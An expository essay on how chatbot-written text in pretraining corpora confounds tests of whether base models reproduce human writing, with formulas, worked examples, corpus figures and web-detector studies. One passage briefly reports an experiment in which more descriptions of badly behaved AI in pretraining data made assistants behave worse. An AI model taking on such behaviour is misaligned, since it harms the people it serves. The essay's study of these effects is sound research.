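# Model-generated text in pretraining data as a confound in tests of base-model fidelity

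## What a fidelity test of a base model measures

A large language model learns to predict the text in a large collection of documents, its corpus. A fidelity test measures how closely the model reproduces human writers by comparing its output with human writing or with people's answers to survey questions. The results bear on a dispute about whether these models do anything more than predict text. If a model only predicts, its output should follow the same distribution as its corpus, and a consistent voice that the corpus doesn't explain would be evidence that the model does something more. This inference has become harder to draw since chatbots came into wide use, because newer corpora also contain text written by language models. A model that accurately predicts such a corpus may fail to match the human distribution and sound like an assistant for that reason alone.

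### Base models and post-training

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a stretch of text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. During pretraining, developers run the model on passages from the corpus and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside the network, to raise the probability of the tokens that came next. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes this as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor, because the better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it takes to store that text.

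A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not trained further. It continues documents of any kind. Post-training is the further training, on dialogues, human preferences or rewards, that turns a base model into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which developers give the model dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust its parameters to make the Assistant's turns more helpful and accurate.

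A base model can act as an assistant without post-training if the prompt looks like a dialogue with one. Researchers did this in 2021 with a prompt of fourteen sample conversations, which made a helpful reply the most likely continuation without changing the model's parameters. This matters for testing because a prompt's layout alone can make a base model sound like an assistant.

### Why training rewards a match with the corpus

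Pretraining minimises the log-loss, also called cross-entropy. For each token, this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Write $p$ for the corpus distribution (the distribution of the text the model trains on) and $q$ for the model's distribution in the same context. Since $-\log q(x)$ equals $-\log p(x)$ plus $\log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$, averaging over the corpus gives

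$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[-\log q(x)] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q).$$

The first term, $H(p)$, is the entropy of the corpus, the average surprise that remains even for a predictor with exactly the right probabilities. It depends only on the text, so training cannot lower it. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from corpus to model, the extra loss from predicting with $q$ when the true distribution is $p$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. A model therefore reaches the lowest possible loss when its probabilities equal the corpus frequencies.

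Suppose that after a certain question the corpus continues with "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 70% has an average loss of 0.88 bits, which is the entropy of the corpus's answers. At 50% the loss is 1 bit, and at 90% it is 1.10 bits. The loss is higher at 90% because the model loses more on the "no" cases than it gains on the "yes" cases.

The direction of the divergence also matters. The penalty grows without limit as the probability the model assigns to text in the corpus approaches zero. Probability assigned to text that never occurs in the corpus is penalised only because it leaves less for text that does. The objective therefore favours covering everything in the corpus, including rare text.

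All this describes a network at minimum loss, which real networks do not reach. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, make the weaker assumption that pretraining removes errors that the network could easily learn to correct. If a model were 70% confident on some set of questions and right on only 60% of them, lowering its confidence there would reduce the loss, so a well-trained base model should already have made that correction. They prove parts of this argument and regard the assumption itself as plausible.

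Long outputs raise a separate difficulty, because a model that is very close to its corpus one token at a time can still drift over a page. In pretraining the model always predicts from real text, but in generation it predicts from its own earlier tokens, so small errors build up. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) cites an earlier theorem that, for a model with divergence $\varepsilon$ from the true distribution, the entropy of its output at step $t$ can differ from its log-loss by as much as $\varepsilon + \sqrt{\varepsilon t}$, which grows with length.

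### Two accounts of a base model

According to the pure-predictor account, a base model only estimates the distribution of its training text and has no character of its own. *Simulators*, an essay published in 2022 under the pseudonym janus, is an influential statement of this view. It compares the model to the laws of physics and the characters in the model's output to things that move according to those laws. An animal's aims are not part of the laws of physics, and in the same way a character's aims need not be the model's. A model that continues a villain's speech will just as readily continue his enemy's. The essay also points out that the model's predictions never influence which text comes next during pretraining, so training does not directly reward steering events towards an outcome.

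An experiment by Marks and colleagues fits this account. They wrote prompts in which a user is about to flip a coin to assign one of two tasks, and they had the model complete the result. One task was among those that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a post-trained model, most prefers in Anthropic's tests, and the other was among its least preferred. In one such prompt, Sonnet 4.5 continued with the outcome leading to the preferred task 88% of the time and with the other outcome 1% of the time. Across fifty variants, its base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%, as a predictor of coin flips should. However, the tasks were chosen based on the post-trained model's preferences, so the experiment could have missed a preference peculiar to the base model.

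The rival view is that a base model is itself persona-like, meaning that it shows a stable voice, preferences or self-description across contexts that do not call for them. The best argument for this view starts from a limit of the loss argument, which establishes where perfect training would end but little about the errors a finite network still makes. Those errors might be random, or they might consistently favour one kind of speaker.

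A formula from Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, helps to state the disagreement exactly. They write the distribution of human utterances $u$ in a context $c$ as a mixture over the hidden states $z$ of possible speakers:

$$p^*(u \mid c) = \int p^*(u \mid c, z)\, p^*(z \mid c)\, dz.$$

Sampling from a pure predictor is like choosing a speaker who fits the context, then choosing something that speaker would write. A bare question fits many speakers, and a pure predictor spreads its probability over them in the same proportions as its corpus, whereas a persona-like model keeps producing text from the same one.

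Some evidence comes from the models' internal activations. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of post-trained models playing hundreds of roles and found the directions along which the roles differ most. The main direction runs from bards and ghosts to consultants and reviewers, with the default assistant near the consultants. For Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, they repeated the analysis on the base version, using text from the post-trained version, and got nearly identical directions. They then pushed the activations of two base models along the assistant direction and sampled completions of openings such as "My job is to". The completions shifted towards helpful professions such as therapist and consultant.

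Much of the material for an assistant is therefore in place before post-training. But the researchers had to push the models to bring it out, which is a weaker result than finding that a base model speaks this way by default. They also trace the directions to human characters in the pretraining text, and a pure predictor would learn those characters too. A stronger version of the rival view, in which the base model is an agent that uses its predictions for its own ends, has few defenders. Marks and colleagues describe it as extreme and set it aside.

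### The main kinds of fidelity test

**Calibration.** A model is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of the questions where it puts 70% on its top answer, it gets 70% right. For multiple-choice questions, a tester can read the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D directly. For open questions, Nakkiran and colleagues sample many answers, group those with the same meaning ("Paris", "It's Paris"), and take the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models do well on this measure when they answer directly, but post-trained models do so less reliably.

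Calibration is a weak requirement, since a model that ignored the question and always reported the overall answer frequencies would meet it. On factual questions, calibration is measured against the correct answers, so a calibrated model need not answer as people do. The choice of questions also matters, because Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation for good calibration requires near-optimal loss on each set of test questions. They think this is plausible when the set resembles a reasonably large part of the pretraining text.

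**Survey answers.** Here the reference is a distribution of human opinions, and the usual score is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If 70% of people answer "yes" and 30% "no", and a model gives 90% and 10%, the distance is (0.2 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.2. A model that gives 50% and 50% is at the same distance but has a lower log-loss on the human answers, so the two measures can rank models differently.

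*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) averaged this distance over questions and social groups, using American opinion polls and other sources. It estimated each model's distribution in three ways: from token probabilities, from a sequence of thirty sampled answers, and from percentages the model stated directly. The method greatly affected the score. GPT-4 scored 0.55 by token probabilities and 0.23 by stated percentages, while a uniform guess scored 0.36. Thirty draws from the true human distribution would score about 0.12 because of sampling error. All five models were post-trained. Base models follow instructions unreliably, so testers mostly have to use token probabilities or sampled continuations with them.

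Perplexity expresses a model's log-loss per token as an equivalent number of equally likely options. A loss of 1 bit gives a perplexity of 2, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Perplexity depends on both the model and the text. In November 2026, OpenAI published results for 13 of its models, measured on a fixed set of its own code (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). A better score on that code does not necessarily mean a closer match to diaries or forum posts.

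A useful test of fidelity compares a model's perplexity on human text with its perplexity on text it generated itself. Kang and colleagues reason that if the model has captured the human distribution, both texts are draws from the same source and should be about equally probable. Cao and colleagues call a model entropy-calibrated when the two losses are equal. In the yes-or-no example, the model at 90% fails this test, with a loss of 0.47 bits on its own answers and 1.10 on the human ones. Equal losses are necessary for fidelity but not sufficient, since the model at 50% has a loss of exactly 1 bit on both and passes while still being wrong about people.

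Base models also fail this test in a way unrelated to character. Cao and colleagues found that the entropy of their output rises above their log-loss as the text gets longer, which is the accumulation of errors described above. Instruction tuning, a form of post-training, lowers the entropy but raises the loss on human text.

A tester can measure diversity by drawing several continuations of the same context and comparing them with each other. Self-BLEU measures how much their word sequences overlap, so a low value means more variety. The Vendi score estimates how many distinct meanings the set contains, and a value near 1 means that the model keeps producing the same thing. Neither metric uses human text, so a model that produced random words would score as very diverse. The same scores are hard to compute for human replies because a recorded conversation usually has only one per context.

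MAUVE compares model text with human text and gives a score from 0 to 1. It clusters the texts by their numerical representations, then lowers the score when a cluster common in human text is rare in model text, or the reverse. It can detect only differences that the representations preserve.

### Two references

These tests compare a model with people or with correct answers, but pretraining fits the model to a corpus. Kang and colleagues state that a pretrained model approximates human speech "assuming the corpus itself is representative". That assumption was never quite true, because people who write on the web are not a representative sample of everyone, but people did use to write nearly all of the text.

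It is now less safe to assume that a pretraining corpus consists of human writing. Marks and colleagues note that information about earlier chatbots enters pretraining corpora and appears to influence the personas of current assistants. Cao and colleagues found that miscalibration shrinks faster with model size in newer model families than in older ones. They suspect the cause is a change in the data, especially in mid-training, the last phase of pretraining, when developers often add curated, synthetic or instruction data. They could not check because the training details of three of their four families are not public. Even a perfect predictor of a corpus would reproduce any difference between that corpus and human writing, and a fidelity test would count the difference as the model's error. The test therefore doesn't show how much of a newer base model's deviation from the human distribution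 was already in its corpus.

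## How generated text changes the score of a perfect predictor

Suppose that language models wrote a fraction $a$ of a corpus and people wrote the rest. Call $a$ the contamination share. (In machine learning, "contamination" more often means that benchmark questions have leaked into the training data, which is a separate problem.) If $h$ is the distribution of the human text and $g$ the distribution of the generated text, the corpus distribution $p$ is a weighted average of the two:

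$$p = (1-a)\,h + a\,g.$$

A perfect predictor reproduces $p$. Subtracting $h$ from $p$ leaves $a(g-h)$, so the model's total variation distance from human text is

$$\mathrm{TV}(p, h) = a \cdot \mathrm{TV}(g, h).$$

If people answer a yes-or-no question "yes" 60% of the time, chatbots answer it "yes" 95% of the time, and 10% of the corpus is chatbot-generated, then the answer in the corpus is "yes" 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 95% = 63.5% of the time. A perfect predictor gives "yes" that probability. Its distance from people is 0.035, a tenth of the 0.35 distance between chatbots and people.

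This model is exactly calibrated on held-out text from the same corpus, and no further training on that corpus could improve it. Its error appears only in the comparison with people, and is well below the roughly 0.12 that sampling error alone produced in the benchmark by Meister and colleagues.

Researchers also use this formula in reverse to estimate $a$. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026), a study of peer review, takes word frequencies from human abstracts and from chatbot paraphrases of them, then finds the value of $a$ that makes the sentences in a new collection most probable. It credits the method to Liang and colleagues. The result is an average for the whole collection, so it doesn't give the share for any particular kind of text.

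Generated text also varies. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) treats $g$ as itself a mixture of the distributions of many models. Only the average of that mixture affects the distance, so contamination does harm when chatbots lean the same way. If half the generated answers came from chatbots that say "yes" 95% of the time and half from chatbots that say it 25% of the time, the average would be 60%, and contamination would not change the score on this question.

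### The share depends on the context

A model predicts from a particular context $x$, and some contexts are far more common in generated text than in human text. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a text containing $x$ is generated:

$$w(x) = \frac{a\,g(x)}{a\,g(x) + (1-a)\,h(x)},$$

where $g(x)$ and $h(x)$ are the probabilities of the context under generated and human text. After $x$, a perfect predictor gives an answer $y$ the probability

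$$p(y \mid x) = w(x)\,g(y \mid x) + (1-w(x))\,h(y \mid x).$$

This has the same form as the mixture over speakers that Kang and colleagues use, with only two kinds of speaker.

When 10% of the corpus is generated, the odds that a text is generated are 1 to 9. If the context is 21 times as likely in generated text as in human text, the odds become 21 to 9, so 70% of the texts with that context are generated. The model then answers "yes" 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 60 = 84.5% of the time, and its distance from people is 0.245, seven times the average distance for the same model and corpus.

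| Likelihood of the context in generated text, relative to human text | Generated share $w(x)$ | "Yes" from a perfect predictor | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 times | 1.1% | 60.4% | 0.004 |
| Equal | 10% | 63.5% | 0.035 |
| 9 times | 50% | 77.5% | 0.175 |
| 21 times | 70% | 84.5% | 0.245 |
| 100 times | 91.7% | 92.1% | 0.321 |

A few tokens can produce a ratio of 21. Ratios multiply from token to token, so five tokens that are each twice as likely in generated text give a ratio of 32. If only 1% of the corpus were generated, a share of 70% would need a ratio of 231, which still takes only about eight such tokens.

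The average of $w(x)$ over contexts drawn at random from the corpus is $a$. But testers write their own prompts, and if those prompts resemble chatbot text, the test will measure the model on the contexts where contamination is heaviest.

The effect of generated text on the score also depends on the kind of test. With $a$ at 10%, the corpus distribution gives every human document at least 90% of the probability it would have in a purely human corpus. The extra loss over a whole human document is therefore at most $\log_2(1/0.9)$, about 0.15 bits, however strange the generated text is. Averaged over a thousand tokens, that is too small to notice. A few lines of human writing are usually enough to push $w(x)$ close to zero, after which the generated text hardly affects the predictions. Perplexity on long human documents is therefore a poor detector of contamination. A short survey question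 contains little human writing, so $w(x)$ can stay well above zero and the generated text can still affect the predictions.

In the context with the 70% share, the perfect predictor also fails the test that compares a model's loss on its own output with its loss on human text. Its loss is 0.62 bits on its own answers and 1.22 bits on people's.

When the model writes at length, its own words become part of the context, so the style it opens in, whether a chatbot's or a person's, becomes more likely to continue. Across many samples from this context, about 70% will read like a chatbot throughout and about 30% like a person. Someone who read only a few of them could easily conclude that the model had a settled voice.

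### Why question-and-answer prompts raise the share

Base models follow instructions unreliably, so the tester has to write a document in which the next token is the answer. The obvious choice is a question with a space after it.

In a chatbot transcript, a direct answer follows nearly every question. In human writing, the question may be rhetorical. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) points out that another question may also come next. People do write exams, interviews and lists of frequently asked questions, but these make up a small part of human text.

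Developers have added to the imbalance by putting instruction data into pretraining. *Training on the Test Task* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) lists Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo among the models trained this way. The developers of StableLM 2 reworked some of their pretraining datasets to look more like question answering. People wrote some of this material, so not all of it is contamination in the sense used here, but the text that chatbots wrote raises $g(x)$ for exactly the layouts that testers use.

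In an experiment in the same paper, newer base models had no apparent advantage over older ones on two sets of questions, ARC and HellaSwag, when the test scored the probability of each answer as a continuation of the text. When the researchers reformatted the same questions as multiple choice with lettered options, the newer models scored higher than the older ones. They attribute this to practice with the format. The experiment measured accuracy and did not directly test the effect of generated text, but it shows that the influence of newer training data can depend on how the tester lays out a question.

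Some phrases are almost enough on their own to identify text as model-generated. Šekrst found no instance of "as an AI language model" in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, a corpus that predates the spread of chatbots. In Dolma, a later corpus, the phrase occurs about once in 3.6 billion tokens. Hardly anyone writes it except when quoting a chatbot, so $h(x)$ is close to zero and $w(x)$ is close to 1 even if very little of the corpus is generated.

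The case of a plain question is less clear. Šekrst asked the base version of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, about its inner life in five layouts. The model spoke as an AI in the first person in 765 continuations, and 74% of those came from the layout in which a chatbot in a story answers the question. With the labels "Q:" and "A:", the rate was only 0.8%. These labels are much older than chatbots, and their ratio may not be far above 1.

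This result is a reason not to assume that every question makes a model answer as an assistant. But it probably understates the influence of generated text, since an answer can follow a chatbot's opinions and style without mentioning AI. A billion-parameter model may also miss cues that a perfect predictor would use. Researchers have to measure the ratio for each prompt and corpus.

Some tests put generated text in the prompt. Kang and colleagues took real conversations between people and chatbots and had base models write the user's next turn. Although part of each document is generated, a person wrote the turn that the model has to predict, so a perfect predictor that kept track of the turns would still produce a human turn. It would do so less often if its training corpus also contained synthetic dialogues in which a chatbot had written both sides.

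### Contamination in a comparison of old and new models

Researchers seldom know $a$ for the models they test, let alone $w(x)$, but they usually know the release date. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats davinci-002, an OpenAI model, as a relatively "clean" base model because developers may have trained newer ones, such as Llama or Mistral, on other models' output. The study also tested the 405-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1. If two such models differ in how closely they match human writing, contamination is one of several possible reasons.

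Newer models also tend to be trained on more data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues list 0.3 trillion training tokens for the Pythia models of 2022 and 15 trillion for Llama 3 8B, from 2024. Filtering has changed too. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mixtures by testing which ones did best on benchmarks, which can change the selection of human text as well as the amount of generated text. Newer models may also have different architectures and training recipes, including a mid-training phase.

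A causal diagram has arrows from release date to contamination, scale, filtering, architecture and recipe, and from each of these to the fidelity score. It should also have arrows from filtering and recipe to contamination, because a filter can remove generated text and mid-training can add it. There may also be an arrow from scale to contamination, if developers have to include more recent web pages to build a larger corpus.

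Suppose a researcher sees that newer base models sound more like assistants and concludes that a newer architecture, or more thorough optimisation of the prediction objective, gives a model a character. For architecture, the trouble lies in this path:

$$\text{architecture} \leftarrow \text{release date} \rightarrow \text{contamination} \rightarrow \text{fidelity score}.$$

Architecture and the score would be correlated along this path even if architecture had no effect. Contamination is a confounder here, and the researcher has to hold it fixed, or otherwise block the path, before drawing any conclusion about architecture or the objective.

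If the question is instead why a particular model answers "yes" so often, contamination is part of the answer, and holding it fixed would remove the effect the researcher wants to explain. The same problem arises when a researcher asks how a new filter changes fidelity, because the filter may work partly by letting in less generated text.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied a closely related problem with 56 base models. In their diagram, release date affects both computing power and the amount of training on the test task (data that resembles the benchmark), and all three affect accuracy. With the same computing power, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, which contains exam questions, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems.

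They couldn't observe how much each model had already been trained on these tasks, so they fine-tuned every model on the same large set of task examples. This eliminated the gap between old and new models on both benchmarks. They estimated that training on the test task accounted for 7.1 points on MMLU and 16.8 on GSM8K, and that the direct effect of release date was indistinguishable from zero. The estimate assumes that further training on the task eventually stops improving scores and that every model reached that point. On two harder benchmarks, MMLU Pro and the hardest level of MATH, the same fine-tuning narrowed the gap but did not close it.

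The remedy is hard to apply to fidelity tests. Fine-tuning every model on human answers would teach them the distribution that the test is supposed to find, and would partly erase what the base models were like before. Fidelity tests need other controls, such as models trained on corpora whose contents are known.

The bias can also improve a model's score. Suppose people answer "yes" 60% of the time, but a model has learned the human answers badly and would answer "yes" 50% of the time, a distance of 0.1. Now suppose a quarter of the relevant contexts are generated text, where the model correctly predicts "yes" 95% of the time. Overall, the model answers "yes" 61.25% of the time, and the distance falls to 0.0125. It looks like a better model of people because the effect of the generated text nearly cancels its error on the human answers. A newer model's good score therefore doesn't prove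 that its corpus is free of generated text.

### Whether a trait exists and where it came from

One could object that if a base model has an assistant's voice, it doesn't matter where the model learned it. People also pick up their manners and opinions from others, and we don't conclude that they have no character.

This is correct about the existence of the trait. A model that says "yes" 84.5% of the time where people say it 60% of the time is a poor substitute for survey respondents, whatever the cause. Traits learned from text can also have consequences later. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues in which adding more descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to the pretraining data made the assistant behave worse after post-training. Adding more descriptions of well-behaved systems had the opposite effect.

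The dispute about base models is largely about where their traits come from, since only a trait that the corpus doesn't explain counts against the pure-predictor account. A voice learned from generated text in the corpus gives no reason to think that a model trained to predict only human writing would have the same voice.

The reverse inference also fails, because finding plenty of assistant text in a corpus shows that copying could explain a model's voice but leaves open whether it explains all of it. Šekrst makes a similar point about chatbots that deny being conscious. Tracing the denial to the training data explains its wording but doesn't prove that no inner state contributes to it.

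In a perfect predictor of a contaminated corpus, the trait varies with context, but the objection also depends on the trait being stable. Such a model answers "yes" 84.5% of the time in a context typical of chatbots and 60.4% of the time in one that is ten times more likely in human text. A tester who used only chatbot-like prompts would miss this drop and might conclude that the voice is stable. A model with a real persona would keep answering like an assistant even in diaries, old letters and forum arguments.

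A weak model might do some of this because it can't tell contexts apart. If it ignored context, it would produce "yes" 63.5% of the time everywhere, which is too often for a diary and not often enough for a chat transcript. That would be a prediction error but not a bias toward the assistant, because the model would still produce "yes" exactly as often as the corpus does when averaged over contexts drawn from the corpus.

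A model that gave the assistant's answer, "yes", more often than that answer occurs in its corpus would be miscalibrated on held-out text from the same corpus, and contamination could not explain the error. Checking for this miscalibration is a cleaner test than any comparison with people, but it requires access to the corpus, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that the pretraining data of most recent models is not public.

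## How generated text enters pretraining corpora, and how much there is

Few developers publish their corpora, so researchers have to estimate the generated share indirectly. Developers' technical reports describe the text they generated for training, sometimes with token counts, and surveys of the web estimate how many crawled pages came from chatbots. Together, these sources show that the generated share cannot be negligible in the corpora of several recent base models, though neither gives the share for a particular corpus.

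### Text that arrives with the web

Most large corpora draw on Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of the public web that gains a new snapshot roughly every month. These snapshots may include pages written with a chatbot, which can then enter the general web text used for the first and longest phase of pretraining. Developers know that such pages are there but don't know which ones they are, because the archive doesn't record how pages were written.

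People also post their conversations with chatbots online, and these transcripts enter pretraining corpora the same way. They are probably a small part of the web, but they share the question-and-answer layout of many test prompts. Some of the self-identifying phrases that Šekrst counted in Dolma may come from such transcripts.

Surveys of the web measure this route poorly. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, note that Common Crawl misses pages behind logins and much of social media. Their detectors also score a comment thread as a single document, even if its posts have different authors.

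### Text that developers make

Developers also knowingly add text written by models, called synthetic data. Alibaba's Qwen models, whose base versions anyone can download, show how the practice grew. In *Qwen2 Technical Report*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) state that they used Qwen models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it. They also added "high-quality multi-task instruction data", as in previous Qwen models. This data pairs tasks with good responses and is normally used in post-training. The Qwen2 corpus held over 7 trillion tokens, but the report gives no count for the model-written text or the instruction data.

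According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the developers generated text on mathematics, code and general knowledge with Qwen2-72B-Instruct and a mathematical counterpart, both of them post-trained. They then filtered the output with reward models, which score responses and are usually used to train assistants on human preferences. Any test of the Qwen2.5 base model is therefore a test of a model trained partly on assistant-written text that was filtered for preferred responses.

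*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) puts Qwen3's pretraining corpus at 36 trillion tokens and states that Qwen2.5 models wrote "trillions" of them, as textbooks, questions and answers, instructions and code. Two trillion, the least that "trillions" can mean, would be nearly 6% of the corpus, and the true share may be several times higher. The developers obtained trillions more by extracting text from PDF documents with one model and refining it with Qwen2.5. That text is hard to classify because people wrote the documents and a language model then revised the wording.

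The developers trained the model on about 30 trillion tokens, then raised the proportion of synthetic, scientific and coding data for a second stage of about 5 trillion. The average share of generated text across the whole corpus therefore understates its share near the end of training.

Rewriting existing pages with a model has become another large source of generated text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), researchers had a model rewrite each document in a web corpus as a Wikipedia-style article. The rewrites averaged 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for a typical original. If a corpus held one rewrite for every original, half of its documents but only 36% of its tokens would be generated. The developer knows which documents are rewrites, but some of the original pages may also have come from a chatbot.

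*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually detailed counts of synthetic text. Trinity Large is an open model with 400 billion parameters. DatologyAI, the company that prepared its data, generated over 8 trillion tokens, including about 6.5 trillion of rewritten web text, 1 trillion in languages other than English, and 0.8 trillion of code. The developers trained the model on 17 trillion tokens sampled from a mix of 20 trillion. If all the synthetic text went into that mix, it made up about 40%, but the report doesn't state how much of it did.

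The kind of rewriting matters as much as its volume. DatologyAI's methods included converting web pages into question-and-answer pairs and giving prose a more pedagogical tone. The question-and-answer pairs raise the generated share $w(x)$ for survey-style prompts. The change in tone makes human writing sound more like a helpful explainer, which researchers also look for as a sign of an assistant persona.

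Synthetic text also passes from one developer to another. According to *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, about 70% of the corpus came from data that the chip company NVIDIA had released for pretraining. The report describes part of the NVIDIA collection as "instruction-like data", and one of the datasets is called Nemotron-Pretraining-SFT-v1, where SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, a form of post-training on example responses. Instruction data assembled by one company can thus reach another company's base model, and the second company depends on the first for information about what wrote it. Two base models from different developers may therefore have learned the same assistant's habits from the same files. Motif's developers also changed the mixture continuously during training, so an overall share doesn't show what the model was trained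 on at a given time.

A chatbot can influence a corpus by filtering it, even if it writes none of it. Qwen2.5's developers used post-trained Qwen2 models to score the quality of candidate documents and to balance the subjects covered. Such a filter might keep chatbot-written pages at a higher rate than others. It might also keep more of the human writing that resembles a chatbot's, and then the human part of the corpus would differ from ordinary human writing even after every generated document was removed.

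### How much of the web is generated

Several studies published in 2026 estimate the share of generated text on the web. Their results differ in large part because they address different questions.

Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026, and corrected their results for detector errors. They counted a page if a language model wrote or revised its text. For the 2026 Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 snapshots. They reported the share that a detector flagged, without correcting for its errors.

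Two other studies covered only new material. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled English pages by the month the Internet Archive first saved them. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the search marketing agency Graphite, covers 55,400 English articles and lists dated up to March 2026. It counts an article as AI-written only if the text is primarily AI-generated.

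| Study | Pages counted | Date | Detector | Generated share | False positives on human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages in a crawl with at least 500 characters of main text | August 2026 | Open Pangram, Binoculars | 24% | 4.5% on English-only pages with Open Pangram, before correction |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages in a crawl | July 2026 | Open Pangram | 10% | About 1% |
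| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages with a date after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | Open Pangram | Over a third | About 1% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages | First half of 2025 | Pangram v3 | 35% | None above 50 words, in small tests |
| Graphite | New English articles and lists | First quarter of 2026 | Pangram, Copyleaks, GPTZero | 50% | 1.4% to 1.8% |

The studies of new pages give higher figures because a crawl also contains years of older writing. The trends differ for the same reason. Graphite found that the generated share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues found that the generated share of the whole crawl has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 in the two years before. Both can be right, because if half of all new pages are generated, the generated share of the whole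 crawl keeps rising towards half.

Generated text is unevenly spread across the web. In August 2026, Visokay and colleagues estimated that it made up 32.8% of English-only pages and 17.0% of pages with no English. The share was 29.5% on .com domains but only about 6% on .edu and .gov. It was 11.6% among the few hundred domains most central in the web's network of links and 27.5% among the least central.

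Generated pages tend to share a positive tone, so their effects on a fidelity test would not cancel out. Dolezal and colleagues ran a sentiment classifier on their samples and found an average positive score of 0.70 for pages written with AI and 0.34 for the rest. The generated pages were also 33% more similar to one another in meaning, by the researchers' measure. Style did not become significantly more uniform as the share of generated text rose, but they measured style only by comparing three-character sequences.

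### How detectors work and where they fail

All these figures depend on detectors. Pangram is a classifier trained on labelled examples of human, edited and generated text. Binoculars, which needs no labelled examples, divides a text's perplexity under one language model by a baseline computed from the predictions of two models. It classifies the text as generated if the ratio is low, which means that the text is more predictable than expected.

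Suppose a detector flags a fraction $s$ of generated pages (its sensitivity) and a fraction $e$ of human pages (its false-positive rate). If the true generated share is $\theta$, the flagged share is $f = s\theta + e(1-\theta)$, and therefore

$$\theta = \frac{f - e}{s - e}.$$

If 33% of pages were model-generated, a detector with a sensitivity of 72.5% and a false-positive rate of 4.5% would flag 27% of all pages. Visokay and colleagues correct for detector errors with a more elaborate version of this calculation, in which the error rates vary with language, length and type of site.

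Measuring $s$ and $e$ is difficult. To measure false positives, Visokay and colleagues ran Open Pangram on web pages from before 2022, when almost nobody published generated text. They had set its threshold to flag 1% of human writing in benchmark collections, but it flagged 4.5% of the early English-only pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. A commercial version, Pangram 4, flagged 2 of 20,100 early pages, so the open model's flags were almost certainly mistakes. Those mistakes clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates set off the detector.

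Sensitivity is harder to measure, because nobody has a labelled sample of generated web pages. The estimate of 72.5% comes from benchmark texts. Including the collection Open Pangram was trained on would have raised it to 89.9% and lowered the estimated prevalence by about a fifth. For languages other than English, measured sensitivity was 36%, and more than half of the non-English pages were in languages missing from the test sets.

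The second detector, Binoculars, was barely better than chance on actual web pages, so the estimate depends mostly on one detector. The stated interval of 22.9% to 24.4% is therefore probably too narrow.

The gap between this study and Pew's is more troubling. Both used the same open detection model on English pages from the same archive, a month apart, but this study's estimate was 32.8% and Pew's was 10%. Missed detections explain little of the difference, because correcting Pew's 10% for a sensitivity of 72.5% and a false-positive rate of 1% raises it only to about 13%.

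Part of the gap may come from the choice of pages. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with little main text, which were 42% of all captures. If people wrote every excluded page, the study's English figure would fall to about 19%. Visokay and colleagues also removed menus and other boilerplate before scoring a page, but Pew Research Center did not. The two studies also set different thresholds. Pew chose its threshold to match a commercial version of Pangram, and the two versions then agreed on 96% of pages. Until someone runs both methods on the same pages, anything from 10% to a third is a defensible estimate for English pages in mid-2026.

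**Edited text.** In a collection of 258 texts that people had written together with a model, Open Pangram flagged 94% as generated and Binoculars 34%. In a typical text, the model had written about three quarters of the words. The gap is partly due to different definitions of generated text, and the right definition depends on the fidelity test. A chatbot that polishes a person's essay may change the style but not the opinions, which would affect a comparison of writing but perhaps not a survey question. Graphite measured its low error rates on articles that a model had written in full, and did not test its detectors on drafts that a person had then edited.

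Binoculars flags predictable text, which can include formulaic human writing. It produced more false positives than Open Pangram on .gov and .edu pages, where official and academic prose is common. Using such a detector to assemble a "human" reference set would remove the most predictable human writing and make any language model look worse by comparison.

Dolezal and colleagues found that Pangram v3 fails to detect text from davinci-002 and babbage-002, two older OpenAI base models without a chatbot's post-training. This matters less here, because such text is unlikely to sound like an assistant.

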